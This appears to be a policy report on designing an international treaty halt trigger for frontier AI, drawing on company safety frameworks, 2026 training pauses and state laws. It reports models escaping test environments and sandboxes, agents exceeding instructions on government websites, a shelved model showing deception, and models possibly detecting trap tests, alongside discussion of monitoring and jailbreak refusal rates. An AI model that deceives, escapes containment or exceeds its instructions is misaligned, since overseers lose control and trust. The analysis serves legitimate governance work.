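Governments could answer many of these objections by testing models together. If institutes from several countries ran the same tests with the same elicitation methods, they could at least agree on what a score meant. A network of government institutes founded in November 2024 is the beginning of such a system. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union and Japan, but not China.

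The network has concentrated on testing methods. An exercise in early 2025 tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The next one covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks by AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the main purpose of that exercise was to understand problems with the tests, rather than to judge what the models could do.

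In the cyber tests, the two models ran into faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, which may have made them look weaker than they were. Raising the randomness of the output made one model less accurate but barely affected the other. In the fraud and leaks tests, AI models acting as judges disagreed with human assessors about 23 to 28 percent of the time. Findings like these are useful to treaty drafters because they show which test conditions an agreement would have to standardize.

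Members have since agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the results, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They had not settled how much to share when a test itself contains dangerous information, as tests related to weapons often do. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance document in July, with advice on elicitation and on making evaluations comparable.

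This is progress towards common evidence, but the members have not agreed to be bound by it. The US testing centre intends to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network, according to its parent standards agency, NIST (2026). UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers advice that could later inform formal standards, and says the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers.

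The joint cyber tests also avoided the problem of access because they used open-source models that every institute could run itself. A halt trigger would require the institutes to test secret models before release, perhaps through evaluators stationed inside the companies.

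## What follows a crossing: safeguards or a halt

When a model crosses a threshold, companies usually add safeguards and continue. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's handling of Astra in 2026 is the closest any company has come to treating a threshold as a halt trigger, although most of the training OpenAI stopped that year was stopped for other reasons.

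### What the frameworks require

A company can restrict a model's release, its use inside the company, or its further training. Limits on release mainly protect the public from people who would misuse the model. They do little about a model that might cause harm by itself, because the model runs code on the company's computers before any customer has access to it.

| Threshold | Before release | During development |
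|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower weapons threshold | Filters and other protections against misuse | Protection of the weights, but no promise to stop while rivals go on |
| OpenAI, High | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Training may continue |
| OpenAI, Critical | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Safeguards whatever the release plans, and for cyberattacks a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
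| Google DeepMind, critical level for misuse | Measures such as monitoring | Training may continue if the company judges the security of the weights acceptable |

The step from High to Critical matters most for a treaty. At High, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model until it has dealt with the risks. At Critical, it must also deal with them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. This makes sense for a model that can break into well-defended systems, because someone could steal it or it could attack something during a test.

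The frameworks provide for stopping as a fallback. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the three policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if the developer's safeguards were not good enough. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its own pledge to pause, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* noted. When stopping is a fallback, work continues unless someone concludes that the safeguards fall short, whereas a halt trigger stops work until someone shows that they are adequate.

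Internal use gets less attention than release. OpenAI's legal-compliance document applies its risk assessments to models deployed externally, and to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. A treaty that copied the rules on release would not cover models that a company kept for its own researchers.

### Astra and the summer pauses

On August 7, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and limits on network access, but let other work on the model continue.

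Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said this might be the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

On August 18, OpenAI reported a much broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather evidence that the models were aligned (behaved as intended) before the large run began. Many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety and alignment work.

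The threshold did not cause all of this. In August OpenAI cited both the suspicion about Astra and July's Hugging Face incident, in which models broke out of a test of their hacking skills. But in September it described the two-week pause as a response to the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also linked the pause to the incident.

The dates support this explanation, since a two-week pause that was over by August 18 must have begun by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The reason for the hold on the largest run is less clear. The run was for future versions of Astra, but OpenAI was waiting for higher security standards in its training environments, and it needed those after the incident anyway. OpenAI also told Axios that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

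OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, once the new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Four days later it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

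In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It therefore considered the framework's condition for ending a halt already met when it confirmed the crossing, so the confirmation led to no halt. The suspicion in August did delay Astra, but the framework's halt clause had no separate rule for suspected crossings.

OpenAI supported the release with evidence about both misuse and the model's own behaviour. In a set of cyber tests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests, modelled on the July incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

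OpenAI still limited access to the strongest cyber tools, at first to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. This followed the usual pattern of adding safeguards and continuing, this time at OpenAI's highest level.

### The September pause and the shelved model

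On September 25, about three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. In one case, agents had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Hours after the disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted this as the company's second halt in three months.

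Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a more specific cause: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September. Both accounts may be right, as OpenAI was dealing with several incidents at once. Neither describes the crossing of a capability threshold, and a model does not need Critical hacking skills to exploit a configuration error of this kind.

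On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

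OpenAI released a model that crossed its highest cyber threshold, and less than a month later it shelved a successor over behaviour for which it had no threshold. Both decisions were probably reasonable, because a very capable model that stays within the limits set for it may be safer than one that does not. A treaty trigger based only on capability would not reflect that difference.

OpenAI also published its training guidelines that day. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the team must write a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone who did not help write the case writes a dissenting report, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI must also be ready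 to pause every affected run if it discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case.

These rules are closer to a working halt trigger than the Critical threshold was. They tie a stop to a failed safeguard, and staff can act on them within minutes or hours. But OpenAI was still implementing them when it published them, and everyone with a veto works for the company.

OpenAI resumed training on October 23, four weeks after the pause began. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models, after tightening security and barring internet access during frontier training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company built an offline environment and had its strongest models try to break out. In these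 tests, models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

In November, the month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's 2025 thresholds had drawn this distinction less clearly.

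The table separates the stoppages by cause.

| What stopped | When | Main cause | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | Two weeks, after the July incident | Hugging Face incident | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| Largest planned training run | Until August 28 | The incident, and probably the suspicion about Astra | New safety and security requirements |
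| Astra work below the new security standard | From August 7 | Suspected Critical capability | Moving each workload to secure systems |
| Astra's release | Until September 3 | Suspected, then confirmed, Critical capability | OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were sufficient |
| Training and internal use of the most advanced models | September 25 to October 23 | Incidents involving OpenAI's agents and a research model | Offline training environments and tests of their security |
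| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled on September 28 | Deception and exceeding its task | OpenAI released a later model instead |

### One company's pause compared with a treaty

Other developers did not stop when OpenAI did. Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The leading companies had signed a joint letter on "pacing" development, but it did not commit them to pause together. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described its pause as a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI has since called for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

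The US government did not want to spread the pause either. In the week OpenAI stopped training for the second time, President Trump and President Xi agreed to share information on AI dangers. According to Condon, Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume training, and events soon cast doubt on its first decision. The security requirements for the August restart included network controls designed so that a single compromise could not give a model unauthorised internet access. Within about a month, a configuration error had let a research model reach the internet. An outside inspector might have missed the error too, but would not have been falling behind competitors every week that training stayed paused.

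The framework also did not prescribe the two broad pauses that OpenAI took. It had a halt clause for Critical cyber capability, but no rule for pausing several models after an incident and no minimum length for a halt. OpenAI deserves credit for improvising the pauses, but governments cannot rely on a developer to halt when its own rules do not require it.

Still, the episode is evidence that a halt is practical. OpenAI stopped its most valuable training runs, kept some safety work going, and restarted in stages. It also added ongoing monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models does. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had not been monitoring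 the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do.

### What a collective halt would have to define

A treaty would have to state which training stops, for whom, for how long, and what evidence would end the halt.

The word "training" covers several stages of development but leaves out internal use and evaluation. OpenAI's summer pause applied to reinforcement learning, the stage at which models often act with tools. If a treaty stopped only that stage, developers could continue pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, and apply reinforcement learning to a stronger model after the halt. If it stopped all training but allowed internal use, developers could use AI agents during the halt to improve the methods for the next run. A ban on training alone would also not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, which happened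 during an evaluation.

But stopping everything would make a halt hard to end, since developers need some training and testing to find out whether their safeguards work. OpenAI kept its smaller runs going for this reason. A treaty could allow such work below a limit on computing power, as long as the limit covered each developer's total use. If the limit applied to each run separately and were set at 1 percent of a banned run, a developer could match the banned run's computing power with 100 permitted runs.

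Who has to stop should depend on the cause. If one developer's model crosses a capability threshold, a treaty could halt every developer, because the closest rivals may soon cross it too. An open internet connection at OpenAI is a weaker reason to stop Google. After an incident, the treaty could halt the developer concerned at once and give the others a short period to show that they do not have the same fault.

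The length of a halt also involves a trade-off between simplicity and safety. A fixed term is easy to verify, but developers could wait it out without fixing anything. An open-ended halt gives them a reason to improve their safeguards, but it also lets a slow developer delay the others. Suppose one laboratory can meet the agreed standard in four weeks and another needs twelve. If each restarts when it is ready, the first gains eight weeks on the second. If they restart together, the first must wait eight weeks, and the second has little reason to hurry.

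The voting rule matters just as much. If every party must agree to extend a halt, any one government can make it expire, but if every party must agree to lift it, any one government can keep the whole industry stopped. A majority vote avoids both problems, but the United States and China may each refuse to let other states decide when their companies can train models.

States would also have to agree on what evidence is enough to end a halt, and OpenAI's tests show that this standard is difficult to set. At Astra's refusal rate of 91.5 percent, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters and monitors behind the model's refusals, so the true risk could be much lower, and states would have to judge the whole system.

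Astra's perfect record in the trap tests needs similar care. A model that misbehaved in 3 percent of cases would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing 100 independent tests, and a model that recognised the traps could pass them all. States may find it easier to agree on tests of the training environment, because it is clear whether an escape attempt has succeeded. They could require outside testers to attack the environment for a set period, which would restart whenever the testers found a new way out.

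## Who decides, and who can change the threshold

At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, with some board oversight. Each company can also rewrite its own thresholds. An international halt trigger would give both powers to governments, which would have to trust one another to use them fairly.

### The people who make the call

OpenAI's chief executive decides on the advice of an internal group. The board can overturn the decision and is the only body in the chain that does not answer to the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information.

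Safety advice offers little protection if executives ignore it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. If the case for proceeding rests heavily on comparisons with competitors, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer tell both bodies after deciding. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves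 after consulting the Trust. The officer decides what unclear parts of the policy mean.

One of the two, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. He may be right, but a government that wanted a halt trigger would not let someone who had already rejected halts in general decide when to apply it.

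Anthropic's employees provide some check on the company. At least 200 of them see the unredacted risk reports, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside reviewer examines whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council were to approve the company's response to an alert. As at the other two companies, nobody in the process represented any government.

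### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

In 2023 Anthropic promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it had measures to keep the risk acceptable. It restated the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which also set out what would happen if a model needed stronger protections before they were ready.

Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If none were good enough, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if it could not secure them. It would also track the abilities of models still in training, and if one matched the model that needed the protections, it would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic expected to need the harshest measures rarely, but this was still a halt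 clause, although it bound only Anthropic.

Anthropic dropped the promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy lists the company's own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The change is large for AI research automation. The old policy required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop foreign states from stealing a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. That level of security is now a recommendation. Anthropic's own plan at the same threshold is to research better security, log and monitor its critical development work, test its models' alignment and safeguards more thoroughly, and publish the results, but the plan does not oblige it to stop.

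Anthropic's two main reasons were that pausing alone might not reduce overall risk and that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. It also argued that one company might be unable to meet the higher standards. It cited the research institute RAND, which had judged the strongest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Governments had moved slowly in the meantime. Anthropic could have defined its higher standards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

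Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. They explain that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences could be very expensive. Governments under a halt treaty would also be tempted not to admit a crossing, because whole industries would be at stake. Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy. In 2024, he had presented the companies' if-then commitments as prototypes for regulation.

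Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny that an unfavourable risk report will not. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation.

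They came to accept the new version because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have kept the old promise, and they preferred honesty about that. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards. Their argument is persuasive for a voluntary policy but discouraging for anyone hoping to build a treaty on one. Anthropic removed the clause that most resembled a halt trigger after less than two and a half years, before ever having to use it.

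Anthropic can still choose to pause. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The policy permits this but does not appear to require it. A pause in general release also does not have to affect training or internal use, and Anthropic can end it without asking anyone.

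The table gives the policy's full history, with the changes that matter most for who decides and on what basis.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | No more fixed tests; longer intervals between full assessments; replication becomes a checkpoint |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | New thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
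| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Promise to pause removed; company plans separated from industry recommendations; risk reports introduced |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer definition of research acceleration; explicit freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
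| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | New definition of research acceleration; fewer staff guaranteed sight of unredacted risk reports |

Some of these changes came at convenient moments. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. The company said the short deadline led to rushed, poorer tests. Version 2.2 narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that Anthropic first applied it to a model. The company said the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the filters, which a few dishonest employees would hardly affect. Both explanations are plausible, but in each case Anthropic was relaxing a standard that it had to meet itself.

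Other changes were neither clearly stricter nor clearly looser. In February 2026, the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" a team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has covered only models that could replace scarce world-class expertise, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. If a treaty had adopted "Anthropic's threshold" by reference, every party's obligations would have changed in May without any party agreeing to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new definitions of two thresholds among the changes since the previous report, so readers could not compare the two reports directly.

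### A threshold met on a forecast

In November, Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the decision in an amended share prospectus that the company filed on November 10, but found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

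The two statements are compatible because the threshold covers a doubling in the pace of progress that the company has either observed or expects. Acting on a forecast makes sense because, by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. Its immediate response, however, was only to announce that it was evaluating the implications and would publish more.

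METR, an outside organisation, had been able to check an earlier stage of this judgement because it saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in that report. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. It thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR could not publish some of the relevant material, including forecasts for future models, because Anthropic had redacted it to avoid helping competitors.

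If this threshold had been a halt trigger, one company's confidential forecast could have stopped training around the world. Governments would need access to that forecast. They would also need a rule for handling a finding about a company's future research rather than about a model that inspectors could test.

### Clauses about competitors

Even Anthropic's original promise to pause had an exception. Under the first version, which Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk to the world because it had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government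 to regulate.

Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strict requirements that a rival's behaviour could loosen. It now begins with weaker ones that a rival's behaviour can tighten. An appendix on competitors sets out when this happens for "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research automation threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
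- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay its own work until it does.

Neither commitment applies when several companies have similarly capable models and one of them is careless. A halt would be most valuable in that situation, which is likely because the leading companies' models already have similar abilities. Anthropic would strongly consider pausing even then, but has not promised to. It has also committed to adopting a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable, but this does not necessarily require any delay.

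OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases still has the older form, which lets the company loosen its own requirements when a competitor is careless. Before using the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, and it must share information to support its claim that it remains more protective than the rival.

These clauses are understandable, because strict filters on one model will not stop criminals who can already use an equally capable model without them, and the company that pays for filters may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. The same reasoning applies to a pause. In the invented example below, each of two developers decides whether to pause, and the numbers show how good each outcome is for the first developer.

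| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Developer continues | 2 | 1 |

If the chance that the rival pauses is p, pausing is worth 3p on average and continuing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Pausing is therefore better only if p is above one half. Both developers would prefer a joint pause, but each will continue if it doubts the other will pause. A treaty with reliable inspections could remove that doubt, which would also remove the reason for a competitor clause.

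The example assumes that developers value safety more than a lead. If continuing alone were worth 4 instead of 2, continuing would be worth one point more than pausing, whatever the rival did. Inspections would then not be enough, and the treaty would need a penalty of more than one point for continuing.

Copying a competitor clause into the treaty would again leave each party unsure whether the others were complying, and also whether any of them might claim an exemption. If the clause followed OpenAI's wording, one party's violation could allow every other party to lower its safeguards to just above the violator's. The evidence of a violation would often be secret, so states would struggle to confirm it as rigorously as OpenAI promises to, and a government that wanted to resume training could simply accuse a rival.

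Chemical weapons treaties provide a precedent. Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war, reserved the right to ignore the ban if an enemy broke it. They had in effect promised only not to use the weapons first, and they kept stockpiles for retaliation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations to its articles. When one party violates it, the others can restrict that party's rights or take the case to the United Nations, but they remain bound by the convention.

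No treaty can fully prevent states from being released from their obligations. Under the general law of treaties, a state may suspend its obligations if another party's serious breach radically changes everyone's position, and an illegal training run could well do that. But the state would have to show that another party had breached the treaty, whereas a competitor clause could also be triggered by a developer in a country that never joined. Drafters could deal with such developers separately, for instance by cutting off their supply of advanced chips, so that the treaty would not collapse as soon as an outsider moved ahead.

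Anthropic recommends that developers protect highly capable models against the strongest plausible attackers that aren't bound by a credible safety regime. Under a binding treaty that worked, developers in member states could therefore spend less on defending their models from one another.

### What outsiders can do

In 2026, three new arrangements gave people outside the companies more access. None of them gave outsiders the power to stop a training run.

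Anthropic introduced external review of its risk reports in February. Reviewers receive the full report, apart from anything the company must withhold for legal reasons, and may publish their disagreements and their opinion of the redactions. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since April, reviewers have needed the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can also request a review itself.

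Otherwise, Anthropic has to commission a review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the company or the Trust considers the public version significantly redacted. The November decision makes this condition more important but harder to apply, because Anthropic has declared the threshold met without identifying a model that meets it. The timing also limits what reviewers can achieve. They may receive a report up to a week after the board does, when the executives have already approved it, and they then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier.

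In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September to embedding a team of outside evaluators, from an organisation such as METR, with lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. They had started work by November. Embedding evaluators would solve much of the evidence problem that a treaty faces, because they can watch a training run as it happens.

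Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike those supervisors, however, Anthropic's evaluators are there at the company's invitation and don't work for an authority that can order it to change its conduct. A treaty could also place evaluators inside companies but have them report to an international body with authority to act on their findings.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on September 29, covers more of the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside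 auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. According to Basu, Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord covers supervision but leaves the companies to decide how dangerous a capability has to be before they act.

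| Arrangement | What outsiders see | What they can do | Who still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review at Anthropic | Nearly complete risk reports | Publish disagreements and criticise redactions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Daily work, much as employees do | Check compliance, report incidents, help assess alignment | Anthropic |
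| Auditors under the White House Accord | The company's controls | Tell a board committee whether the controls work | The company and its board |

Anthropic has also dropped its promise to notify the US government when a model needed more than the basic level of protection. The promise was in version 2.2 of its policy but is not among the governance commitments in version 3.4. New laws on safety frameworks may still require similar reports.

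### How states change a list of chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention also depends on a technical list that can go out of date. Its three schedules name toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Only the convention's member states can change the schedules, though chemical companies can lobby their governments.

Changing a schedule is easier than amending the treaty, because any party can block an amendment by voting against it at an amendment conference. A state sends its proposed change to the head of the treaty's organisation, who assesses the consequences within 60 days. The 41-member Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If it recommends the change and no party objects in the next 90 days, the change is approved. If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides,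 by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified.

Changing the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of controlled chemicals can take about a year even if no state objects. States first changed the schedules in 2019, after the attempted murder of a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions in October 2018, and Russia made its own proposal. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first proposal. By contrast, Anthropic issued five versions of its safety policy in 19 weeks in 2026, and a new version can take effect on the day the company publishes it.

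A delay that long would be dangerous in AI, where a definition can prove flawed within weeks. Anthropic has defined research acceleration three ways since February, and if states had adopted the first definition, they might still be negotiating its replacement.

The chemical treaty can work even though its schedules change slowly, because its ban does not depend on them. It prohibits any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, so the Salisbury attack was illegal even though the agent was not on the list. A halt treaty could similarly combine a list of thresholds with a general clause covering other models that pose a comparable danger. That clause would be harder to write than the chemical ban, which depends on a substance's purpose, because a frontier model has many purposes. It would have to refer to likely harm instead, and the parties would need a body that could decide disputed cases quickly.

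A treaty could also make it easier to tighten a threshold than to loosen it. A technical body might be able to add a capability or lower a level within days, while any relaxation would need a two-thirds majority and a waiting period. The body could overreact and stop training needlessly, so its emergency changes should expire unless the parties vote to confirm them. The body could then tighten thresholds almost as fast as a company can tighten its own, but no developer could relax the rule it has to meet.

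## How legislators have used company frameworks

Legislators have already had to decide how much of a company threshold to put into law. They can require each company to write and follow its own framework, copy the companies' categories of danger into the legal text, or define the harm they want to prevent and leave each company to work out which capabilities could cause it. California, New York and the European Union have mixed these methods, but none has set a capability level, so companies still decide how capable a model must be before they have to act.

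### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) relies mainly on the companies' own frameworks. Large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards follow, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. A large developer is a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

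SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

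This list probably excludes an attack in which human hackers use a model as an assistant and cause $2 billion in damage, because people would be directing it. It also omits AI research automation. SB 53 exempts lawful activity of the federal government as well. The same exemption would make a treaty ineffective, because each party would worry most about the other governments' programmes.

The drafters gradually moved away from capabilities. An early draft, which set the threshold at 100 deaths, did "not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans, according to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee. By September 2025, lawmakers had merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, according to another analysis for the Assembly.

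Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But it can rewrite the framework whenever it likes, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law does not forbid a change like Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a strict promise is easier to break than a vague one. Still, the law makes it harder for a company to quietly ignore its framework, because it bars companies from making materially misleading statements about their compliance and from punishing safety staff who report violations.

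The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison of frameworks shows how much self-written rules can differ. xAI set numerical limits on model behaviour, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Meta set its threshold for stopping development at models that could uniquely enable a catastrophic attack. The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

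### New York's retreat

New York first chose to define the harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have banned developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model committing a crime without meaningful human intervention. Companies would have judged the risk first, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations.

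The governor signed the act in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which became law on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the ban and the injunctions and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York remains stricter than California on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours rather than 15 days.

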